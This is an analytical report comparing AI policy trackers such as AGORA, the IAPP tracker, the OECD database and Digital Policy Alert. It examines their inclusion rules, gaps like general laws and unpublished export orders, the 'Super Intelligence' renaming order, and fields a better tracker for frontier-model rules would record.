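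AGORA's staff find candidate documents in official databases, researchers' informal lists and other trackers, including those of the IAPP and the OECD, so an omission in one tracker can spread to another. One person decides whether to include a document, and two people then code it against 77 themes, such as bias or evaluation.

To test the coding, separate pairs of staff coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell to 0.43 on the theme where they agreed least. The test did not cover the decision to include a document, which matters more for finding out what is missing.

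In July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully coded documents, 140 of them US federal laws, regulations or sections of them. It now has more than 1,000, and its staff still update it. The Emerging Technology Observatory published version 1.30.0 of the *AGORA Dataset* in June 2026. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, general laws are "excluded by design" and many documents within AGORA's scope are not yet in it.

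### Four other designs

| Tracker | What gets in | Unit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP global tracker | AI laws and policies in selected places, with related laws in a separate column | Country or other jurisdiction | 29 jurisdictions in January 2026 |
| OECD policy database | National AI policies and initiatives | Policy initiative | More than 1,000 initiatives |
| Stanford AI Index | National laws that mention "artificial intelligence" | Law | About 200 laws from 2016 to 2024 |
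| Digital Policy Alert | Government action affecting the digital economy | Policy change and dated event | Thousands of events |

The IAPP writes for people responsible for companies' legal compliance. In the web version of its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson, Denney and colleagues say that it covers "a subset of jurisdictions" and not every initiative in each. They give no test for what counts as an AI law. The column for other relevant laws makes the tracker more useful than a list of AI statutes, but what goes in that column depends on the editors' judgment. Australia's entry includes the Privacy Act and the Patents Act but not the Online Safety Act, although it names the regulator that enforces that act. The IAPP also keeps a separate directory of privacy laws and a tracker of US state AI bills that apply to private organizations across sectors.

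The OECD's database is meant to help governments compare policies. It covers a wide range of what governments regard as AI policy, including strategies, research funding and advisory bodies as well as binding law. But it relies largely on national officials to submit and update entries, so a trade ministry's chip export rule may be left out if the official responsible for the entries works in a digital ministry and doesn't think of export licensing as AI policy.

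The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, measures trends. For its 2025 edition, researchers searched the websites of legislatures in more than 110 countries for the words "artificial intelligence" in each national language, and counted only laws that had passed. Their method is easy to repeat, but a budget law with one sentence on AI counts as much as the EU AI Act. China's 2023 measures on generative AI don't count, because government agencies issued them rather than the legislature.

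Digital Policy Alert, run by a Swiss foundation, tracks policy on the digital economy rather than AI alone. Its staff record developments in areas such as data protection, content moderation, competition and trade. The tracker can therefore include a privacy investigation of a chatbot that doesn't meet any definition of an AI law. Each policy change has its own record with a timeline of events, such as a proposal or a signature. However, users must work out for themselves which entries affect AI developers.

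### A study that inherits AGORA's rule

Research that relies on a tracker's data has the same gaps as the tracker. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined how 684 US federal documents from AGORA covered 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document for a larger project, after researchers compared several models with human experts on six documents. Hung and colleagues compared the results with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was.

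Public administration and national security got relatively high coverage. Finance and healthcare got less, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. The lower coverage doesn't prove that these sectors lack regulation, because general laws may already protect them.

That warning is especially important for finance. Banks and brokers work under a large body of general regulation, and Arnold and colleagues cite securities regulation as an example of what AGORA omits, so the inclusion rule may explain part of the apparent gap. National security may look better covered partly because AGORA divides up the defense act.

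For each risk, the study's researchers convert a sector's vulnerability rating from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Suppose experts rate finance at 3.8 for some risk, which converts to 0.7. If 20 of 100 documents on the risk mention finance, the gap is 0.5. Adding 30 general financial regulations that deal with the same risk would raise the count to 50 of 130 and shrink the gap to about 0.32 without any change in the law.

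The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted rules, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a regulation in force. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention". The results are useful for finding subjects that AI-specific documents rarely mention, but not for deciding which sectors need new laws.

### Searching for "Super Intelligence"

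On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The White House said the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

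The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other nonstatutory documents. It doesn't change the wording of statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. For federal agencies, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes a simple program that predicts demand for a product. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a statutory definition and possible changes to existing laws.

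The November chip rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of rented computing power, shows how this affects a search. In a footnote, BIS cites the order and explains that it uses the new terms in place of the old ones, but some of the old wording remains.

| Text searched | "Artificial intelligence" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the rule | No match | No match |
| Official summary | No match | Matches "AI Diffusion Rule" |
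| Full text with footnotes | Matches the footnote and the name of a 2025 rule | Matches the same places and the name of a BIS division |
| Press release | No match | No match |

A full-text search for "artificial intelligence" still finds the BIS rule, partly because BIS was also repealing the January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* and had to name it. A new rule that repealed nothing might contain the term only in a footnote.

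A tracker's users might not see even the footnote. AGORA's entry for the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, includes a notice that "footnotes, tables, and similar material may be omitted" from the archive's unofficial copy. If staff omitted the footnote from a chip rule, the copy would lack the sentence that links the two vocabularies.

Anyone who searches only BIS announcements for "AI" would miss the November rule, because BIS used "super intelligence" and "SI" throughout its press release. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement on the same rule by the House Select Committee on the CCP, still refers to "AI chips".

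Agencies have followed the order unevenly. According to Giella, the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same except when referring to systems near or above the level of superintelligence.

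Trackers can handle much of this by adding the new term to their searches, although they will also get more irrelevant results. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in almost everything. Senator Bernie Sanders used the term in that sense when he called for a ban. "SI" is a worse search term because it also stands for the international system of units and, in Britain, for a statutory instrument.

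Comparing counts over time takes more care. The AI Index also counts AI-related US federal regulations by searching the Federal Register, and it found 59 in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. If agencies change their vocabulary and the researchers keep searching for the same keyword, the count could fall in the coming years even if agencies are regulating AI more.

A new keyword won't help trackers find rules that use neither term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January relaxed the policy on some chip exports to China, has neither term in its title. On May 31, the bureau (2026) issued guidance on what data center operators may do with "advanced computing items". Trackers can find such documents only by following the agency or searching for the chips.

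### Orders that stay out of public view

Trackers cannot find an order by searching better if the government never publishes it. BIS's "is informed" letters are one example, and Congress has also allowed the agency to withhold most information about license applications. Outsiders learned of the June letter on Fable 5 because Anthropic announced it. In April 2025 Nvidia revealed in a securities filing that the government had told it to get licenses to sell its H20 chip to China. As a publicly traded company, Nvidia had to tell investors about such a large loss of business, but a private company might say nothing about a similar order.

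Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that AGORA contains only written documents and leaves out many informal practices. They warn that this can mislead readers where unwritten rules and power matter more than formal ones. One example is the NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research, because nobody has published a document that a tracker could include.

The online catalog *AI Policy Tracker Tracker* lists gaps that many trackers share, including enforcement actions, lawsuits, defense and intelligence rules, and agency guidance. It calls the guidance gap "minor" but notes that guidance often matters more than statutes. The list omits confidential orders to companies, probably because a catalog of public trackers cannot measure them.

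Compilers could record orders that companies disclose or journalists report, and mark the entries as incomplete. Digital Policy Alert, which logs dated events, would suit this better than a database of legal texts. The record would overrepresent countries with an active press and companies willing to publicize a dispute, but users would at least learn that the power exists.

### Leaving out defense and national security

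Some researchers deliberately exclude military AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization. They call military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leave them out to focus on civilian uses. The assessment uses 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026.

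On several indicators, including incident reporting and controls on deployment, fewer than 30 percent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements. The researchers used only public information, so they can't tell a country with no arrangements from one that keeps them secret. They caution against treating the results as a ranking.

A study of hospital software can reasonably leave out military uses, but the omission is harder to justify in a study of frontier models, because developers sell much the same models to the armed forces and to businesses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, for example, also affected a civilian government contract.

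AGORA includes documents on national security, and the Emerging Technology Observatory lets users filter for documents on military uses. Trackers can include only what officials publish, though. The June executive order, for example, is in AGORA, but users won't be able to tell which models it applies to if the NSA's threshold for covered models stays secret.

### The case for a narrow rule

Compilers have good reason to leave out general laws. Arnold and colleagues call the body of older law relevant to AI "potentially unbounded" and note that people may disagree about whether a particular law applies. AI developers must obey tax law, employment law and the building codes for their data centers, but a database that included all of these would not help readers find the laws that matter most for AI.

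A narrow rule also makes counts easier to compare from year to year. If researchers apply the same test every year, they can measure how quickly legislatures are writing AI laws. With a broader test, the total might rise only because staff found more old statutes.

Counting only AI-specific laws is defensible for tracking trends in AI-specific lawmaking, but not for comparing how strictly countries control AI. A weak AI statute raises a country's count, even though blocking a chatbot under general internet rules does not. The numbers are comparable as counts of documents, but they don't measure how much power governments have over AI.

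Compilers could also include an older law once an authority has publicly used it against an AI system. The GDPR would have qualified in March 2023, when Italy restricted ChatGPT, and Indonesia's rules for online services in January 2026, when the country blocked Grok. Tax law would stay out until an authority used it to control AI. Compilers would always add laws only after their first use against AI, and staff would need to follow enforcement in many languages. AGORA already struggles to screen documents fast enough. If the older laws had their own category, as in the IAPP's tracker, researchers could still count AI-specific laws separately.

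## Do trackers miss the rules that bind frontier systems?

The idea that trackers miss the rules that matter most for frontier models combines three claims that each need different evidence. The easiest to prove is that trackers leave out some binding rules, because one example is enough. AGORA excludes the GDPR, which Italy used in 2023 to restrict ChatGPT.

A stronger claim is that trackers omit privacy, trade and telecom rules more often than AI statutes. To prove that, researchers would need a list of binding rules compiled without using a tracker. They could then draw a random sample from it and compare how often trackers include each type of law.

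The strongest claim is that someone who relied on a tracker would misjudge which rules bind a frontier developer. Counting missing entries can't prove this, because the claim is about what readers conclude. Researchers could give one group of lawyers a tracker and another group ordinary legal databases, ask both to list a developer's duties, and have experts grade the answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

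### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the types of law involved. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None is home to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so their governments must regulate frontier models that companies elsewhere built.

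The researchers read original legal texts published by July 30, 2026. They looked for duties to assess systemic risk, evaluate models, and report serious incidents, as well as prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches. They coded individual provisions because they think existing trackers record which documents a country has but often omit what those documents require, of whom, and with what force.

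An eight-step test determined which documents counted. A document had to either define general-purpose AI or a recognized subclass, such as generative AI, or contain a provision on a risk specific to general-purpose models. Provisions on loss of human control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always met the second condition. A rule in neutral language could also meet it if it named a harm such as voice cloning and explicitly covered AI-generated material. Every document except a national strategy also had to direct an identified actor to do something. The last steps removed expired documents and sorted the rest by legal form.

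An AI model proposed the coding for about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the other 17 jurisdictions.

The 101 instruments that passed the test contained 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

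Of the 20 binding instruments in this collection, 15 imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI, so a tracker that required a definition would miss three quarters of them. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategies. This is some evidence of a pattern, although all 15 were relevant enough to AI to pass the study's own test.

Governments have mostly given AI work to ministries and regulators that already had other supervisory duties. The instruments name 144 public bodies, and about four in five of them existed before they took on AI. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

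Few of the duties apply to the companies that build models. In the study's detailed findings, two of the 136 provisions on evaluation bind a model's developer, one in the EU and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. The study's abstract, however, says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Outside the EU, no binding provision in the study requires a model provider to report serious incidents.

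### What sector rules can and can't do

A quarter of the instruments govern a single sector, such as finance, health or elections. The five financial documents are all formally nonbinding, but four contain provisions backed by a supervisor with enforcement powers. An expert who reviewed the study's findings said a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its license for ignoring the central bank's AI guidance.

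The central bank has no such power over the company that built a bank's AI model. Only four of the 97 provisions in sector rules call for evaluating the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues classify all four as unenforceable. Under older reporting duties, a bank may have to report fraud, a data breach or an outage, but not a serious model failure that causes none of them.

In these jurisdictions, a tracker that left out sector rules would therefore mislead a bank using a chatbot more than it would the chatbot's developer. The study does not cover the laws most likely to surprise a frontier developer.

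The study leaves out the United States and China, national security and defense rules, court rulings, and most technology-neutral law. Schwab and colleagues explain that governments often keep security rules unpublished, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The GDPR's general articles would also fail the eight-step test. The study therefore can't measure the whole gap between what binds AI developers and what trackers record.

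The search method may have widened that gap. The researchers started from OECD and UNESCO inventories of AI policy, then searched the websites of ministries and regulators with an AI mandate. Such a search could easily miss a trade ministry's export rules.

The study comes with 12 worked examples of excluded instruments, showing the step at which each one failed. They illustrate difficult cases, so they can't be used to calculate an exclusion rate. The paper itself explains the exclusion of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which it calls the only binding international treaty on the subject. The convention was excluded because it defines AI in general and mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons.

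### Twelve instruments under three inclusion rules

The table below applies the published rules of AGORA, the Stanford AI Index and Digital Policy Alert to 12 instruments. The AI Index column uses the Index's count of national laws that mention "artificial intelligence". "Listed" means that the tracker has an entry for the instrument. "Allowed" means only that the tracker's rule permits an entry. The table omits the IAPP's tracker because it has no published test.

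| Instrument | AGORA | AI Index | Digital Policy Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| US Executive Order 14409 on AI and security | Listed | Excluded | Listed |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Australia's 2024 online safety standard | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
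| US AI Diffusion Rule | Listed | Excluded | Allowed |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Unclear | Excluded | Allowed |
| US export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Unclear | Excluded | Listed |
| Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT | Unclear | Excluded | Allowed |
| The EU's GDPR | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Indonesia's 2020 rules for online services | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| US defense supply-chain law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |

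AGORA's rule clearly excludes three of the 12, all of them general laws that governments have used against AI companies. Three more are unclear. Whether the rule on rented chips qualifies depends on how a screener treats binding text about chip performance, and AGORA's definition leaves open whether an order to one company counts as a "similar document" to a law or regulation. The AI statutes and AI-specific rules all qualify. One would expect this pattern if AGORA worked well for rules about AI and poorly for other rules that bind AI developers.

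The AI Index excludes 11 of the 12, but mostly for a different reason. It excludes nine because a state legislature, a president, a ministry or an agency issued them. The same rule would exclude China's 2023 measures, which impose duties on developers, but include the recent amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law because it mentions AI, even though it gives developers no specific duty.

Digital Policy Alert covers government action across the digital economy, so its rule doesn't clearly exclude any of the 12. The supply-chain law is a doubtful case because it deals with military procurement.

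The three rules exclude 14 of the 36 combinations in the table. The "allowed" results are based on the trackers' rules, not their databases, so they don't confirm that any tracker left out an instrument it could have listed. Such gaps are likely, though. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which maintains AGORA, says it collects US state and foreign documents ad hoc. Even for federal documents, it aims for a delay of no more than a few months. The June 16 edition of its dataset came out five months before the rule on rented chips.

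One of the four listed entries, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, describes the rule's duties incompletely. Its thematic tags are still "in progress", so a search by theme could miss the rule. Its unreviewed, machine-written summary correctly mentions export controls on chips and models. But it omits that the model controls covered only closed-weight models, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* makes clear. Someone who read only AGORA's summary could wrongly conclude that the rule restricted open-weight models too.

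The rest of the entry is better. AGORA's staff marked the rule as especially important and archived much of its text, including a warning, missing from the summary, to cloud companies that help foreign customers train controlled models. A patient reader could find the duties there, but someone filtering hundreds of entries by theme might not.

The 12 instruments were chosen deliberately, not at random, and most are well known because governments used them on prominent AI systems. If all 12 had been AI statutes, AGORA's rule would have excluded none. The result also depends on whether the selection includes a law or an order made under it, as the GDPR and Italy's order on ChatGPT show. The counts show how the trackers' rules work, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the world's binding law each tracker misses.

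### What trackers do record

Trackers do cover trade law and orders against one company. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) classifies the June letter as an export ban on "ML and AI development". The entry cites Anthropic's announcement and marks it as a non-official source.

Trackers also cover more than Western AI statutes. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy* describes "a particular focus on China" among the countries AGORA covers outside the United States. The IAPP covers China's labeling rules as well as the AI acts of South Korea and Japan. AGORA therefore omits only some of the law outside AI statutes. Its rule leaves out general laws and may leave out orders to single companies.

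Some entries also explain what a document requires. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), for example, lists model providers as the companies concerned and covers subjects such as safety testing and incident reporting. That partly answers Schwab and colleagues' complaint that trackers don't record duties. But the code dates from 2025, and an analyst didn't add the entry until July 2026.

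The compilers warn users about most of the remaining gaps. The Emerging Technology Observatory says AGORA's data can't replace careful analysis of the rules for a particular region, sector or use. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses an AI model to classify AGORA's documents, warns that most of them are American and that the model tends to overstate how much they cover.

These warnings make a careful researcher less likely to be misled, but a legislator who sees only a chart in a presentation may never read them. Readers also learn little about a document's strength from its listing. Hung and colleagues found that most documents that mention a risk or a sector cover it in a few sentences at most. Both AGORA and Digital Policy Alert list Executive Order 14409, which doesn't bind any developer.

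AI statutes also impose duties that the older laws mostly lack, such as assessing catastrophic or systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Neither the GDPR nor export law generally requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Much of what a frontier developer must do throughout the year therefore appears in the AI statutes that trackers cover best.

### Which laws have stopped or changed a frontier model?

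Laws that weren't written for AI have caused nearly all known interruptions to leading AI services. The comparison below includes services built on frontier models, even when an order didn't concern the model itself.

| Measure | Type of law | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| US export letter, 2026 | Export control | Took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide and was followed by a new safeguard |
| Italian order, 2023 | Data protection | Made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and led to an age check |
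| Irish request to Meta, 2024 | Data protection | Delayed training on Europeans' public posts by almost a year |
| Southeast Asian blocks on Grok, 2026 | Online content and cybercrime | Blocked the chatbot for up to three weeks |
| EU AI Act | AI statute | Led to information requests to more than 30 companies |
| California's SB 53 | AI statute | Requires published safety frameworks, but has no known effect on a release |

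The export letter is the strongest case, although, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it left the company's other models available. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the license requirement after 18 days. The letter was the only measure in the table that interrupted a service because of fears about a frontier model's hacking abilities.

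The other interruptions had narrower reasons. Italy acted over personal data, and the countries that blocked Grok acted over sexual images. These interruptions mostly changed access, notices or filters, and none is known to have made a developer retrain a frontier model.

China's 2023 measures are hard to classify because they name AI but get their force from older laws. They also give officials the clearest power to prevent a launch. The Hangzhou company's experience suggests that a review can change a model, but there is little public evidence about how reviews have affected China's most capable models.

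No AI statute is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model. Comparing these statutes with privacy law is partly unfair, though, because California's relies on disclosure and the EU's has had less time to be enforced. The EU's AI Office could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, while privacy regulators had been enforcing the GDPR for almost five years when Italy acted against ChatGPT.

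Interruptions are also easier to see than prevention. A developer might strengthen a model's safeguards before launch to comply with the AI Act, and customers would never notice. Schwab and colleagues studied what laws require, not what companies do, so they can't show how often this happens. Researchers could investigate by comparing developers' tests and safeguards before and after the duties took effect, if the companies shared their records.

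Even with those reservations, someone who used only AGORA or the AI Index would probably underestimate how quickly a government can take a frontier model offline. AGORA includes Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary reviews, but excludes general laws like the trade law that let Commerce threaten penalties ten days later. This is an inference from the trackers' rules and the events of June, not a finding from tests with readers.

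### What a better tracker would record

Few companies build frontier models, so a tracker for these systems could start with the companies instead of searching every legislature for AI laws. Its staff would follow each developer's announcements, securities filings, lawsuits and disputes with regulators, then identify the law behind each order they found.

Each entry should separate the law from the order and the order from its effect. The June letter might look like this:

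| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 2018 export control act and a rule on foreign military intelligence |
| Company and models | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What it restricted | Access by foreign nationals, including employees |
| Legal force | Presented as binding, with threats of civil and criminal penalties |
| Status | Issued June 12, relaxed for Mythos 5 on June 26, withdrawn June 30 |
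| Practical effect | Both models went offline for all customers |
| Evidence | Company statements, press reports and legal analysis |
| Court review | One customer sued, but no known ruling on legality |

A tracker needs a separate source for the order's legal basis, because a company's announcement may not explain it. Here, Mayer Brown identified the two provisions and questioned how far they extended. A tracker could note such doubts without deciding whether the order was lawful.

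A date and the label "enacted" don't show whether officials are enforcing a rule. AGORA labels documents as proposed, enacted or defunct, but none of these fits the AI Diffusion Rule well, because it spent about 18 months in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. With a separate enforcement field, a developer could see whether officials were applying a rule, had suspended it or had never used it.

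Entries should also state exactly which models a duty covers. For example, South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and according to Schwab and colleagues, a model must also meet tests of technical advancement and severity to be covered. An entry that said only "compute threshold" would not show that many models could fall under the EU's rule but not South Korea's.

Trackers should also copy Schwab and colleagues' practice of recording the strength of a provision's wording separately from the legal form of the document, so that a guideline containing "must" isn't classed as a statute. This can still miss informal power. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A tracker should therefore add evidence of how officials and companies behave, where it exists.

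The study also records 205 cases in which researchers searched an area of governance and found nothing. Without these records, a blank could mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. Each negative result should give the date, languages and sources of the search so that another researcher can repeat it.
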